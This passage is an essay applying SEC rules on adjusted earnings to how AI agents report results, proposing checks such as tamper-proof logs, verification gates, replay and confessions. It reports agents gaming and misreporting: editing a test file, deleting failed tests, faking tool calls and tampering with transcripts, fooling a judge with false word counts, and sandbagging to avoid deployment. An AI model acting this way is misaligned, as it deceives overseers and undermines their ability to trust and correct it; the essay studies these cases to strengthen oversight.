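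Investors seem able to handle having both figures. Christensen and colleagues argue that investors use GAAP and adjusted earnings together, disputing the long-standing claim that they care more about adjusted earnings. For 6.7% of the companies studied, the pattern of share-price reactions suggests that investors saw some exclusions as inappropriate or too aggressive. The SEC forbids companies to publish the adjusted figure alone, so nobody can compare these reactions with how investors would react without the GAAP figure.

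*Non-GAAP Reporting and Investment*, by McClure and Zakolyukina, tries to estimate what a ban on adjusted earnings would do. Researchers can't run that experiment on real companies, so the paper fits a model of managers and investors to the data and simulates the ban in it. When investors see only GAAP earnings, managers who care about the share price invest too little, because write-offs and restructuring charges reduce reported profit. Adjusted earnings lessen this problem, but they also let managers make results look better than they are and invest too much.

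Chicago Booth Review's *Does Non-GAAP Reporting Increase Firm Value?* (2024) reports that, in the model, the excess lowers a company's value by just under 1%. Even with the bias, adding adjusted figures to GAAP raises value by 3.4% compared with GAAP alone. Both estimates depend on the model's assumption that pressure from short-term share prices is the only source of managers' bias.

Black and Christensen (2018), in *Policy implications of research on non-GAAP reporting*, wrote that the SEC staff's guidance "may perhaps have gone too far" and called for slightly looser enforcement. To make companies' adjustments easier to see and check, they wanted more detail in the income statement itself and suggested that auditors might take a more direct role. The staff tightened the guidance again in December 2022.

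None of this evidence is about agents, but the basic reason for allowing adjusted figures applies well to them. A good reference metric is deliberately crude, so an overseer who saw only the repair agent's 60% might replace a good agent and leave the broken test environment in place. A ban on adjusted figures also wouldn't stop the agent from writing that "many cases could not be tested", which would encourage the overseer to make the same adjustment without knowing its size. It seems better to allow an adjusted figure, perhaps only one per report, and restrict how the agent may compute it.

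### Adjustments that mislead

The SEC's staff have had to decide which adjustments go too far. Their answers apply Regulation G's general ban on misleading figures, and most depend on the facts of the case. These answers also apply surprisingly well to AI agents.

The first concerns ordinary costs. A company may mislead investors if its adjusted profit leaves out normal, recurring cash expenses that it needs to run the business. The staff treat an expense as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and at irregular intervals. A separate two-year test governs only whether a company may describe a charge as "non-recurring". If a charge fails that test, the company may still exclude it under another name, provided the result doesn't mislead.

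The rule for agents would be that they may not exclude failures that are a normal part of the work. If the test environment fails for about 40 faults in every batch, coping with it is part of the job. The agent can list those cases, but a headline rate that leaves them out doesn't measure how well it does the work the overseer actually has. The harness can partly enforce this rule by checking how often the same reason for exclusion appeared in earlier reports. An agent might respond by relabeling ordinary failures, much as companies engage in classification shifting.

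Under a related answer, a company that excludes a charge this year but did not exclude similar charges last year has to disclose and explain the change, and may have to recalculate the earlier figures. This is a nuisance for a company but should take an agent almost no effort, as long as the harness keeps the old logs. An agent that starts excluding vague fault reports in June should also show what its May figure would have been with the same exclusion.

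The staff also object when a company removes one-off losses but keeps one-off gains. The SEC brought a case against Trump Hotels over this in 2002. An agent should likewise apply every exclusion without regard to the result. The agent with 100 tasks did reasonably well here, because the 20 broken tasks it removed included 5 that it had passed. If it had removed only the other 15, its rate before partial credit would have been 50/85, or 58.8%, instead of 56.25%. The search for broken tasks has to cover passes as well as failures, as with the repair agent's disputed tests.

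Another answer covers what the staff call "individually tailored" accounting. Adjusted profit can leave out or add amounts, but it may be misleading if it changes the GAAP principles for recognising and measuring them. One of the staff's examples is a company that earns subscription revenue gradually but counts it all when it bills the customer.

Partial credit looks similar. A half-solved task is work the agent has begun and may never finish, and counting it as a pass changes the meaning of "pass" for every task. Under a strict version of the rule, the agent could report 56.25% after exclusions and add that it had partly solved 6 more of the remaining tasks, but it could not count those 6 as passes and publish 63.75%. METR's two alternative figures differ in the same way. Discarding the cheating attempts is an exclusion, while counting them as successes changes what success means.

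A metric that gives no credit for partly correct work may be a poor measure of a task with ten independent parts, since nine correct parts are worth something. Even then, the agent should take its objection to whoever set the metric.

The staff treat it as a violation for a company to call an adjusted figure "gross profit" if it is calculated differently from GAAP gross profit. An agent should likewise not call 63.75% its "pass rate", even with a correct reconciliation underneath, because people will quote the label without the reconciliation.

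Finally, the staff believe that some figures are so misleading that even detailed disclosure of every adjustment can't keep them from misleading investors. The law firm Weil's summary, *SEC Staff Updates Guidance on Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, notes that the staff give no examples. Companies therefore have to guess which figures these are, and the lack of examples would be worse for AI agents, which need to know before they start what they may not do.

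Suppose the repair agent raises its count by deleting 15 tests that its repairs had failed. Its reconciliation could include the line "tests deleted, +15", which would be accurate and complete, but the adjusted figure would still be worthless. The overseer can ban obvious cases in advance, including deleting tests and copying answers from hidden files, but the general ban on misleading reports has to cover the rest.

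## Which figure the overseer sees first

A report can include the standard figure and a flawless reconciliation and still leave its reader thinking about the preferred figure. Suppose the repair agent puts "80% of actionable faults repaired" in the title, discusses it for a page, and gives the standard figure, 60%, in a table at the end. Readers can find the 60%, but it has almost no prominence.

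Item 10(e) requires "equal or greater prominence" for the standard figure. Two figures can't both come first on a page, so the SEC's staff had to decide how to judge equal prominence.

### What the SEC's staff object to

The staff's examples, in Deloitte's *3.3 Presentation of Equal or Greater Prominence*, took their present form in December 2022. The staff treat a non-GAAP measure as more prominent if it comes before the comparable GAAP measure, including in a headline. Deloitte's *3.4 Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* quotes a typical comment in which the staff tell a company that discussed adjusted EBITDA before its net loss to reverse the order.

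A company that puts the GAAP figure first can still break the rule by setting the adjusted figure in bold or a larger font, or by charting only the adjusted figure. If it analyses the adjusted figure at length, it must include a similar analysis of the GAAP figure in an equally prominent place. A company that calls its adjusted profit "exceptional" must also describe the GAAP result just as prominently, even if that result is a loss.

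The reconciliation itself can give the adjusted figure undue prominence if it starts with that figure and works back to GAAP. Although the arithmetic is the same in either direction, a reader who first sees a profit of 30 may think the factory closure merely interrupted a profitable business. If the reconciliation starts with the loss of 40, the reader sees management adding back the cost of the closure.

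The staff also object to a full non-GAAP income statement, which presents adjusted figures for all or most of the lines in the GAAP statement. Such a statement creates many adjusted measures at once and can look like a complete alternative system of accounting. Zhang and Zheng gave a pair of full income statements a lower score than a reconciliation table because a table makes the two earnings figures easier to compare.

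An agent would do the equivalent if it recalculated everything from the 150 "actionable" faults, including the repair rate for each part of the software, the average cost and the comparison with last month. By the second page, the overseer would think there were only 150 faults to repair.

Another of the staff's examples concerns a company that omits amounts from a forecast's reconciliation because it can't get them without unreasonable effort. The company must say so prominently, identify what is missing and indicate how much it probably matters. An agent could do the same when it can't finish computing the reference metric. If the tests never ran on 25 of its 120 repairs, its first line should give the rate as between 47.5% and 60%.

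### How investors read the two figures

These rules would be fussy if readers weighed both figures equally wherever they found them. Two experiments suggest that many readers don't.

In *The Effects of Pro Forma Earnings Disclosures on Analysts' and Nonprofessional Investors' Equity Valuation Judgments*, Frederickson and Miller (2004) asked financial analysts and MBA students, who served as the nonprofessional investors, to estimate a company's share price from background information and an earnings announcement. Some participants saw only GAAP earnings, and others also saw a higher adjusted figure. The students who saw both figures gave higher estimates than those who saw only GAAP earnings, but the adjusted figure did not affect the analysts' estimates.

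The students formed a more favourable impression of the announcement, and that impression led them to set a higher price for the same earnings. They did not simply use the higher earnings in their calculations. Frederickson and Miller think the effect was unintentional, since the students did not seem to be relying on the adjusted figure for information. The analysts used well-defined valuation models, based on cash flows or multiples of earnings, while the students were more likely to use rules of thumb.

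Elliott (2006), in *Are investors influenced by pro forma emphasis and reconciliations in earnings announcements?*, varied the emphasis on the adjusted figure and whether the announcement included a quantitative reconciliation. Nonprofessional investors responded to the emphasis on the figure rather than its presence, again apparently unintentionally. A reconciliation weakened the effect.

The reconciliation had the opposite effect on analysts, who saw the adjusted figure as more reliable and gave it more weight when judging the company's performance. Elliott's dissertation on the same question, summarised in The ABO Reporter's *2004 ABO Outstanding Dissertation Award Announcement and Abstract* (2004), compared two layouts for a company with a GAAP loss and an adjusted profit. Analysts ignored the adjusted figure when the two earnings statements came one after the other, but it influenced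 them when a reconciliation set the statements side by side.

| Change to the announcement | Nonprofessional investors | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted figure added to the GAAP figure (Frederickson and Miller) | Higher share price | No effect |
| More emphasis on the adjusted figure (Elliott) | More favourable judgement | Little effect without a reconciliation |
| Reconciliation added (Elliott) | Emphasis matters less | More reliance on the adjusted figure |

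The analysts were not necessarily wrong, since an adjusted figure is easier to check when its workings are shown, and adjusted earnings often predict later performance well. But a reconciliation is supposed to help readers question the adjusted figure, and the analysts may have treated it partly as a sign that the figure could be trusted.

Results from experiments with invented companies may not hold for people trading with their own money. *Pro Forma Disclosure and Investor Sophistication* (Allee, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2007) tested this with stock-market data, using trade size to separate less sophisticated investors from more sophisticated ones. The less sophisticated investors relied more on press releases that contained an adjusted figure, and they relied more on that figure when it came before the GAAP one. Placement made no difference to the more sophisticated investors. These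 findings agree with the experiments, but they are weaker evidence of cause because trade size is a rough guide to who is trading and companies choose their own placement.

Putting the standard figure first may reduce the preferred figure's influence without removing it. Elliott found no effect from the mere presence of an adjusted figure, but Frederickson and Miller found one, as did Allee and colleagues.

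### Companies lead with the better number

Before the 2003 rule, companies could arrange their press releases largely as they liked. Bowen, Davis and Matsumoto (2004), in *Emphasis on Pro Forma versus GAAP Earnings in Quarterly Press Releases*, read 1,518 releases from 253 companies and scored each earnings figure from 5 (in the headline) to 1 (absent). Adjusted earnings came first in 64% of the releases. GAAP earnings appeared only in the financial statements at the end in 17% of releases, while adjusted earnings appeared only there in 2%.

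Companies gave more emphasis to whichever figure had improved since the same quarter of the previous year. Those with an adjusted profit and a GAAP loss emphasized the adjusted figure more. The individual effects were modest, but Bowen and colleagues conclude that placement was "neither random nor boilerplate". *Relative Emphasis on Non-GAAP Earnings in Conference Calls* (2020) reports a similar pattern in conference calls, where companies stress adjusted earnings more when those exceed GAAP earnings or reach a benchmark that GAAP earnings missed.

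Under pressure, companies quickly began putting GAAP earnings first more often. The share of sampled releases that did so rose from 19% in 2001 to 51% in 2002, after the Enron scandal and the SEC's warning but before Regulation G took effect. Some of that rise is due to how the sample was chosen, because it consisted of companies that had reported adjusted earnings in early 2001, and some of them later stopped.

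A company can put its adjusted figure first without trying to mislead investors. *Disclosure Prominence and the Quality of Non-GAAP Earnings* (2021) covers 2003 to 2016, when many companies still put adjusted earnings per share first despite the SEC's prohibition. On average, their adjusted figures were of higher quality than those of companies that put the GAAP figure first. The minority that used placement to mislead tended to have weaker monitoring by investors.

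This is a serious argument against a fixed order because it suggests the rule suppresses a useful signal. An agent might likewise lead with 75% because the test environment failed through no fault of the agent's. But the signal from companies is probably reliable because investors punish those that abuse it, and the paper finds that investors ignore prominence when the adjusted figure is poor. An overseer who reads a report once isn't monitoring the agent that closely. A fixed order seems the safer default until somebody shows that an agent's choice of headline tracks the quality of its figure.

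### Whether an overseer reads like an analyst

Many people who oversee agents are experts, but the pace of the work makes it doubtful that they read like analysts. Someone who reads 300 reports in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. A method and the time to apply it seem to have protected the analysts in Frederickson and Miller's experiment. At 96 seconds per report, even a software engineer with 20 years' experience will probably go by impressions.

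The overseer can write a rule before the reports arrive, though, such as "investigate any batch with a repair rate below 65% of all assigned faults". This rule serves roughly the same purpose as an analyst's valuation model. The overseer then looks for one number, and the title matters much less.

Expertise alone does not always keep a reader from being swayed by a preferred figure. In *The impact of pro forma profits on analyst forecasts* (2007), an experiment outside the United States, analysts who saw both pro forma and GAAP figures forecast higher earnings than analysts who saw only GAAP. The suggested reasons are positive framing and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. The higher forecasts could have been the better ones if the excluded costs were truly one-off. A specialist outlet also repeated OpenAI's uneven comparison of Astra with Sol, even though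 it had the footnote about the harness.

Experts may also get used to an exclusion. Ashby and colleagues found that when a company has an adjusted figure, both managers and analysts now supply one in 74% of cases, up from 67% in 2003–2012. The share of cases in which only managers supply one has fallen from 13.6% to 5.4%. Managers may have become more reasonable. But analysts' own exclusions now also contain costs that persist, which they largely did not before, and Ashby and colleagues wonder whether analysts have become weaker gatekeepers. Similarly, an overseer who has read "test environment would not start" every day for a month may stop asking why nobody has fixed it.

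These conclusions about overseers are all inferred from investors, but an organisation could test them on its own staff. It could take 200 old reports, put the reference metric first in a random half and the adjusted figure first in the rest, and compare how often readers approve the work. Each person should see only one version of a given report, because reading one could influence how they judge the other.

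### When the overseer is a language model

A language model can read 300 reports without tiring, but the order in which it reads things can still affect its judgment. Models that judge which of two answers is better sometimes change their verdict when the answers are swapped, so careful evaluators run each comparison in both orders. Reading one report with two figures in it is a somewhat different task, and the size of any effect on an overseer model would have to be measured on that model.

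The measurement is easier than with people, because a model can read both versions of the same report in separate sessions with no memory of the other. Suppose an organisation does this with 100 reports and the verdict changes on 18 of them. In 15 of those, the model approves the work only when the adjusted figure comes first, and in 3 only when the reference metric does. If order had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of at least 15 out of 18 going the agent's way would be

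(816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.4%

where the four numbers on top count the ways to get 15, 16, 17 and 18. The organisation could fairly conclude that the layout was affecting approvals. The 3 changes in the other direction give a rough idea of how much the verdicts vary by chance.

Some of the SEC staff's concerns need adapting when the overseer is a model. A large font has no effect on a model that receives plain text, but repeating "80%" six times or calling the result "strong" might. If the monitoring software cuts long reports to fit a limit, the reference metric's position can also determine whether the model receives it at all.

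Often another model condenses the day's reports into a page for a human overseer. Even if the agent complies perfectly, that summary can still give only "80% repaired". Regulation G covers anyone who speaks on a company's behalf, and the duty on agents should similarly extend to summaries of their reports, so that any summary that quotes the adjusted figure quotes the reference metric first. The safest arrangement is for ordinary software to copy the reference metric from the harness to the top of whatever the overseer reads.

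### Two openings of the same report

Both of these invented openings describe the repair agent's work, and last month's agent repaired 100 of 200 faults. The first breaks the prominence requirement:

> **Strong month: 80% of actionable faults repaired, up from 50%**
>
> The agent repaired 120 of 150 actionable faults. This rate reflects its performance more accurately than the overall rate. The rate is 75% if you include 10 reports that were too vague to act on, and 60% if you also include 40 cases affected by an environment issue.

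The second complies:

> **The system repaired 120 of 200 assigned faults (60%), compared with 100 of 200 (50%) last month.** Of the other 80, it tried and failed to repair 30, set aside 40 because the test environment would not start, and set aside 10 because the reports were too vague. Leaving out the 40 environment failures raises the rate by 15 points, and also leaving out the 10 vague reports raises it by another 5, which gives an adjusted rate of 80%.

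The first opening contains the reference metric, the adjusted figure and all the steps between them, but it leads with the adjusted figure, praises it, and starts the reconciliation from it. It also calls the adjusted figure more accurate, which Deloitte advises companies not to even imply. The worst part is "up from 50%", which compares this month's adjusted rate with last month's standard rate and makes a gain of 10 points look like 30.

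The second opening still gives the agent's preferred figure near the top. Moving it to the ninth page would be a mistake, for a reason from accounting theory. *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting* models investors who don't take in everything a company discloses. In the model, adjusted earnings bias these investors' perceptions upwards, but can also bring share prices closer to what companies are worth.

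The same could happen to a hurried overseer. Suppose the agent would have repaired 150 of the 200 faults in a working environment, so 75% is the fairest measure of its ability. An overseer who remembers only the 60% figure underestimates it by 15 points, while one who remembers only the 80% figure overestimates it by 5. The flattering figure is more accurate here, but the agent chose it, and next month it could choose one that is 30 points too high. Putting both figures together at the top gives even a hurried overseer a chance to remember both.

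### The risk of boilerplate

Readers stop noticing text that never changes, so if every report opens with the same three lines, an overseer may soon skip them. The American Bar Association's committee similarly complained that the statement Item 10(e) requires, explaining why an adjusted figure is useful, has become boilerplate.

That sentence became boilerplate because a company can copy it from one report to the next, whereas an agent can reuse "120 of 200" from last week only if the result was the same. A fixed layout also makes a changing number easier to find and lets an overseer compare 20 reports by looking at the same place on each.

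The lines about exclusions could more easily become stock phrases, such as "test environment would not start". Showing how often each reason has appeared would help, for example "40 cases, fifth batch in a row". The layout should also leave one line free, directly below the reference metric, for whatever the agent considers most important that day. The repair agent should use that line to report that the repairs broke the login screen.

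## Checking that a report complies

The repair agent blamed 40 cases on the test environment failing to start. The compliant opening of its report would read the same even if the environment had started properly in some of those cases, so someone has to check the claim against evidence from outside the report.

### Form, arithmetic and substance

| Check | Question | In the repair agent's report | What it takes |
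|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Are both figures and the list there, in the right order? | 60% comes first, then two steps, then 80% | A program that reads the report |
| Arithmetic | Does the list add up to the difference? | 60 + 15 + 5 = 80 | A program that can add |
| Substance | Is each item what its label says, and is the reference figure right? | Did the environment fail 40 times? Do 120 repairs pass the tests? | Independent records, and sometimes judgement |

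If the report follows a fixed template, a program can check its form by confirming that each field holds a number. Free prose is harder to check, because the checker must also detect when the agent discusses one figure at length and barely mentions the other. To check the arithmetic, the program divides 120 by 200, 160 and 150 and confirms that the report's steps match. An overseer can run both checks on every report with almost no effort, but invented numbers will pass if they are consistent with each other.

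A program can check the reference figure if it can run the tests itself, and it can check whether the environment started if the harness logged each attempt. But a person has to read 10 fault reports to judge whether they were too vague to act on, and two engineers might disagree about three of them.

### What the SEC's letters changed

Company practice suggests that a report's form is much easier to check than its substance. Jo and Yang (2020), in *SEC Comment Letters on Firms' Use of Non-GAAP Measures*, studied letters that the SEC's staff sent between 2004 and July 2016. One sample contained 5,958 annual and quarterly reports that the staff had queried, including 1,615 covered by letters that commented on adjusted figures. For the other sample, they read earnings releases by hand and compared 604 that drew comments on adjusted earnings with 674 that didn't, from companies of similar size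 and, where possible, the same industry.

In the hand-read sample, a full adjusted income statement raised the chance of a comment by 51 percentage points. A GAAP loss raised it by 10.8 points, and highlighting adjusted earnings near the top of the release raised it by 7.8, but neither effect was significant once Jo and Yang controlled for a full adjusted income statement. In the larger sample, companies whose GAAP earnings had fallen were more likely to receive a comment.

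Companies with larger exclusions were not more likely to receive a letter, and in one version of the test they were significantly less likely to. It also made no difference whether the adjustments turned a loss into a profit or a decline into an increase, the cases where an adjusted figure seems most likely to change an investor's mind.

In both samples, receiving a letter made a company about 2 percentage points more likely to stop using adjusted figures. The overall rates of stopping were 20% in the larger sample and 8% in the smaller. Companies that kept using adjusted figures wrote more about them, moved them away from the headline and dropped their adjusted income statements. The amounts they excluded did not change significantly.

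This doesn't prove that the staff ignored substance. Exclusions were the second most common subject of the letters on earnings releases, after adjusted income statements. A large exclusion can be proper, for instance when a company closes half its factories, so the staff may have read the explanation and accepted it. Jo and Yang also did not check whether the recipients were already changing their practices before the letter arrived. Still, one would expect this pattern from a reviewer who can see the whole press release but none of the company's ledgers. Such a reviewer can spot an adjusted income statement but would need the invoices to judge a $40 million "restructuring" line.

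### Costs under the wrong label

The SEC (2023) charged DXC Technology, an IT services company, over a line of that kind. Between 2018 and early 2020, DXC's adjusted net income left out costs it labeled "transaction, separation and integration-related." DXC had told the public what the label covered, but it also put tens of millions of dollars of other expenses under that label, which materially overstated its adjusted net income in three quarters.

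Suppose a company has GAAP net income of $50 million, adds back $100 million of integration costs, and reports an adjusted profit of $150 million. The reconciliation follows the correct form and adds up. But if $30 million of those costs were ordinary running expenses, the adjusted profit should have been $120 million. Even a flawless audit of net income could leave this error in place, because GAAP net income is $50 million however management labels the costs.

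The SEC found DXC negligent. The company's informal procedures could not ensure that the expenses under the label matched its own description of the label. DXC agreed to pay $8 million and to introduce proper controls, without admitting or denying the findings. The company that paid $100,000 in 2018 had left the GAAP figure out of two headlines, and an investigator could confirm this by reading them. In DXC's case, somebody had to examine how the company had classified individual expenses, and the charges came about three years after the last misleading disclosure.

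The repair agent could make the same mistake. If 8 of the 40 cases it blamed on the environment were really failed repairs, its adjusted rate should be 120 of 158, or 76%, instead of 80%. The reference metric stays at 60%, because it counts those 8 faults as unrepaired either way.

### Bringing in the auditors

An auditor could check the labels, but US auditors mostly don't. Their opinion covers the GAAP accounts, and Item 10(e) bars adjusted figures from the financial statements and notes. Those figures appear in earnings releases and other documents instead.

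International rules are about to take the opposite approach. The International Accounting Standards Board issued IFRS 18 in April 2024, and the standard applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027 in the many countries that use the Board's standards. It covers "management-defined performance measures", meaning any subtotal of income and expenses that a company devises itself and uses publicly to convey management's view of the company's overall performance.

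The company must describe all such measures in a single note to the accounts. For each one, it must explain how the measure is calculated and why it is useful, reconcile it to the most directly comparable standard subtotal, and give the tax effect of every reconciling item. It must also explain any change since the previous year.

Wherever the law requires an audit of the financial statements, the auditors have to cover this note too, because the notes are part of the statements. IFRS 18 itself doesn't require an audit. The auditors have to obtain evidence that the amounts are right and fit the description, at least down to the size of error they consider material, but they don't have to agree that the measure is a good one. For a company like DXC, they would have to test whether the expenses in the integration line were really integration costs.

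The note does not cover free cash flow or subscriber numbers because they are not subtotals of income and expenses. The standard also excludes measures that managers mention only in speech or on social media, although Regulation G covers speech. Most of the first full-year notes will appear in early 2028, so it is too soon to know how much the auditors will catch.

### Records the agent cannot alter

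An overseer of agents can check substance on every report, provided there is a record to check against. For the repair agent, the check could run like this:

1. Before the work starts, the harness stores the list of 200 faults and the tests where the agent cannot write to them.
2. When the agent finishes, the harness copies the repaired software into a clean environment.
3. It runs the stored tests there and counts the repairs that pass.
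4. It compares that count with the agent's report, and looks up each excluded case in its own log.

The separate copy of the tests is necessary because agents sometimes edit the originals. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, describes an agent that was supposed to write a word counter. The test wrongly expected three words in "hello world", so the agent changed the test file, reasoning that a human auditor would understand. It then submitted no report. If it had left the test alone and declared the dispute, the overseer could have corrected the test and counted the repair.

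Logs need the same protection, because a harness that recounts from a log the agent can edit has no independent record to check the agent's report against. Agents in the same study could not alter their logs. The study contrasts this with the investigation into July's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 7% of the transcripts in that investigation contained faked tool calls, and at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

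Many systems don't release enough for an outsider to recount a reported figure. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems for automated research. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. When only the code is available, an outsider can read it but can't tell whether it produced the reported number. The organisation running an agent is in a better position because it can switch on logging before the work begins.

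### Holding the report until the evidence is in

The harness can also hold back a report until it has checked the claims. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, built such a system for agents doing small machine-learning tasks. Before a task starts, an approval gate requires a list of the evidence that will prove success, including an identifier for the run, the files it should produce, and measures with an acceptable range. After the task, a verification gate looks up the run in MLflow, a program that records machine-learning experiments. A claim goes into the report only if the run exists, has finished and has produced the listed files.

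Chen tried three versions on the same eight tasks. With no gates, and only instructions to reflect on and criticise its own work, the system claimed success on all eight but had no evidence for any of them. With the verification gate alone, two tasks failed. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth before it began. The version with both gates took 26 minutes, and the one without gates took 24.

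The eight claims had no recorded evidence, but recording evidence in MLflow was optional in that version, so a task the agent had completed but not recorded would count as a false claim. Nobody could verify the claims, which is a problem in itself, but the agent may still have done the work.

The case for having two gates is weaker than the paper suggests. In both failures under the single gate, the gate worked and stopped the claim, yet Chen counts them as hallucinations. The approval gate would mainly have saved the time spent on tasks that could not pass. It also blocked a task that the single-gate version had completed. Chen ran each version once, on the ground that a record either exists or doesn't. That is true of the record, but an agent may behave differently on a second try. (The paper's own tables disagree about whether the single gate passed five tasks or six.)

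EviBound also checks measures only when the list asks for it, and then only against a range, such as 0 to 5 for a model's error on new data in Chen's example. The program that does the work also writes the record, so it could log a false number and pass. For a reference metric, the gate should instead run the tests itself and require the report to give the exact result.

### Replaying the agent

A recount can confirm that an analysis gives the result the agent reported, but not whether the agent would have reported a different analysis if that one had come out badly. Counting runs doesn't always help either. An agent might stop after one analysis because the result was good, when a worse result would have led it to try five more. The log would then show a single run, even though the agent had selected on the result.

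Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, published a way to measure this in November. It relies on something no auditor can do to a finance chief, which is to wipe the agent's memory and have it do the job again on different data. Their measure of evidence is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. The method, selective replay, has four steps:

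1. The agent analyses the full data and hands over its p-value and the code that computes it.
2. A program draws random subsets of the data, often a tenth of the original size, and runs that code on each. It separates the subsets where the p-value is at least as good as the reported one from those where it is worse.
3. Fresh copies of the agent receive the original instructions and one subset each. Every copy chooses its own analysis, and then states whether it matches the original.
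4. The program compares how often the copies chose the original analysis in the two groups. An agent that doesn't select on results should choose it equally often in both.

If p is the reported value, a the share of copies that chose the analysis where it looked good, and b the share that chose it where it looked worse, then

corrected p = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

When a equals b, the formula gives back p. The larger a is relative to b, the weaker the evidence becomes.

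Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. It reported that employment had risen in New Jersey after an increase in the minimum wage, with p = 0.0252. Its copies chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsets and 7.2% of the others, so

corrected p = 0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) ≈ 0.043

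This is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. But once the researchers allow for the limited number of replays, the upper bound is 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails their stricter test.

In simulations where every true effect was zero, Luna reported a significant result on 97 of 99 datasets when asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A sound test should give a significant result about 5% of the time, and the replay test did so on 5.1% of the datasets. On data from three published studies with an imaginary or reshuffled treatment, the replay test reduced the rate of significant results from 97.1% to 5.9%.

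The correction also rejects some true findings. When the researchers added a real effect that a test chosen in advance would detect 79% of the time, the replay test detected it 49.5% of the time. With a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%. An overseer who can choose the analysis in advance should still do so.

Replay also takes a lot of computing time. The 5.1% figure required 640 replays for each analysis, and in some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the analysis code took to run. Replay is therefore better suited to a result that will decide a product launch than to a daily batch of repairs.

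The method also assumes that the code does what the agent says it does and that the agent describes its analysis accurately. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "Trust your agent". Replay can correct an honest agent's selection, but someone still has to check for invented data.

An agent's own count of its tests is a poor substitute for replay. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol listed 26 analyses it had run and applied a standard correction for multiple tests, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Replay raised it only to 0.053. Correcting for the full list greatly overstated how much the agent's choice depended on the results. This complicates the simple reconciliation for the best of 20 runs, which works when the runs are interchangeable and the agent always reports the best one.

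Even when agents in the simulations corrected their p-values, they never returned the corrected value as their finding, and only 7 to 25% of the reports with a significant finding, depending on the model, gave it in the opening. A simple check of the report's form would catch this omission.

### A separate report that rewards honesty

In OpenAI's work on confessions, first published in December 2025, a model answers a request and then writes a separate report on whether its answer complied. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that training rewards this report only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it received for cheating and gets another for admitting it.

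In the confession, the model lists each objective its answer should have met, states whether the answer met it, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model admitted that it had missed the word counts. During training, the judge got worse at spotting such failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%, even though the same weak model judged them.

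Barak and colleagues think this happens because an admission is easier to produce and verify than a lie. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, training on the task favours fooling the judge. In the confession, the model only has to show how it cheated, and if the judge can confirm that more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying again.

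A reconciliation shows how much each choice moved the figure, and a harness can check most of it. A confession has no amounts, but the agent can use it to admit that it gave up on a fault and then blamed the environment, which the harness might not detect. A confession could therefore help an overseer decide which labels to investigate.

Confessions will probably help less with misattributed numbers. Models are more likely to leave a failure out of their confessions when it came from confusion than when they broke a rule on purpose, and an agent that copied the wrong number hasn't detected an error to confess. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out anything it wasn't asked about. In one set of tests, training seemed to make confessions worse. The models admitted giving wrong answers on purpose, but often didn't say they did it to avoid a score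 that would have stopped their deployment.

Training one model to give both the ordinary answer and the confession could have side effects, because both come from the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small add-on to the model, which is switched off while the model does its ordinary work. Training the reporter then can't change how the model behaves on the task.

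### Why ask the agent for a figure the overseer can compute

If the harness can count the 120 repairs, it should insert that reference figure into the report directly. The agent still needs to write the rest, because the harness can count the 80 faults that remain unrepaired but can't explain that the agent set 10 of them aside because it found them too vague. The agent's explanation may be wrong, but without it the overseer would have to reconstruct the agent's reasons from a long log.

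The agent's list also makes checking cheaper, since it is easier to test one specific claim than to search a whole report for problems. Suppose again that 8 of the 40 environment failures carry the wrong label. A reviewer who picks 10 of the 40 at random and examines them properly will find at least one of the 8 with probability

1 − C(32, 10) / C(40, 10) ≈ 92%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. A quarter of the work gives a very good chance of discovering that something is wrong. The reviewer should choose the cases after the agent has submitted its list, or the agent could take more care over the ones it expects someone to check.

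Asking the agent for the reference figure before showing it the harness's count may still be useful. If the agent reports 120 and the harness counts 90, the overseer has reason to distrust the agent's other figures, including those that no program can recompute. This adds one line to the report.

### What happens after a breach

A fine would not deter an agent, and warnings seem to be a poor substitute. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, researchers threatened agents with shutdown and hinted to some that an auditor might be involved. They analysed some episodes for what cheating agents knew, and in 35% of these the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. But the hint affected what some agents thought about more than how they acted.

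Sending back any report that fails the form or arithmetic check is more reliable, because it protects the overseer even if the agent is indifferent. The overseer must reject reports only for such breaches, never for a low figure. If the overseer returns reports because 60% is disappointing, the easiest way for the agent to get one accepted is to set more cases aside.

For failures of substance, the overseer can reduce the agent's autonomy. An agent that mislabelled 8 cases could lose the right to exclude anything without a person's approval, and regain it after, say, 20 batches in which the spot checks find nothing. This costs the organisation staff time, which gives it a reason to choose an agent that reports accurately. Errors that the agent discloses should bring milder restrictions than errors the overseer has to find, much as the SEC took DXC's cooperation and its own repairs into account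 when it settled. (Penalties during training are riskier, since a model may learn to hide a breach instead of avoiding it.)

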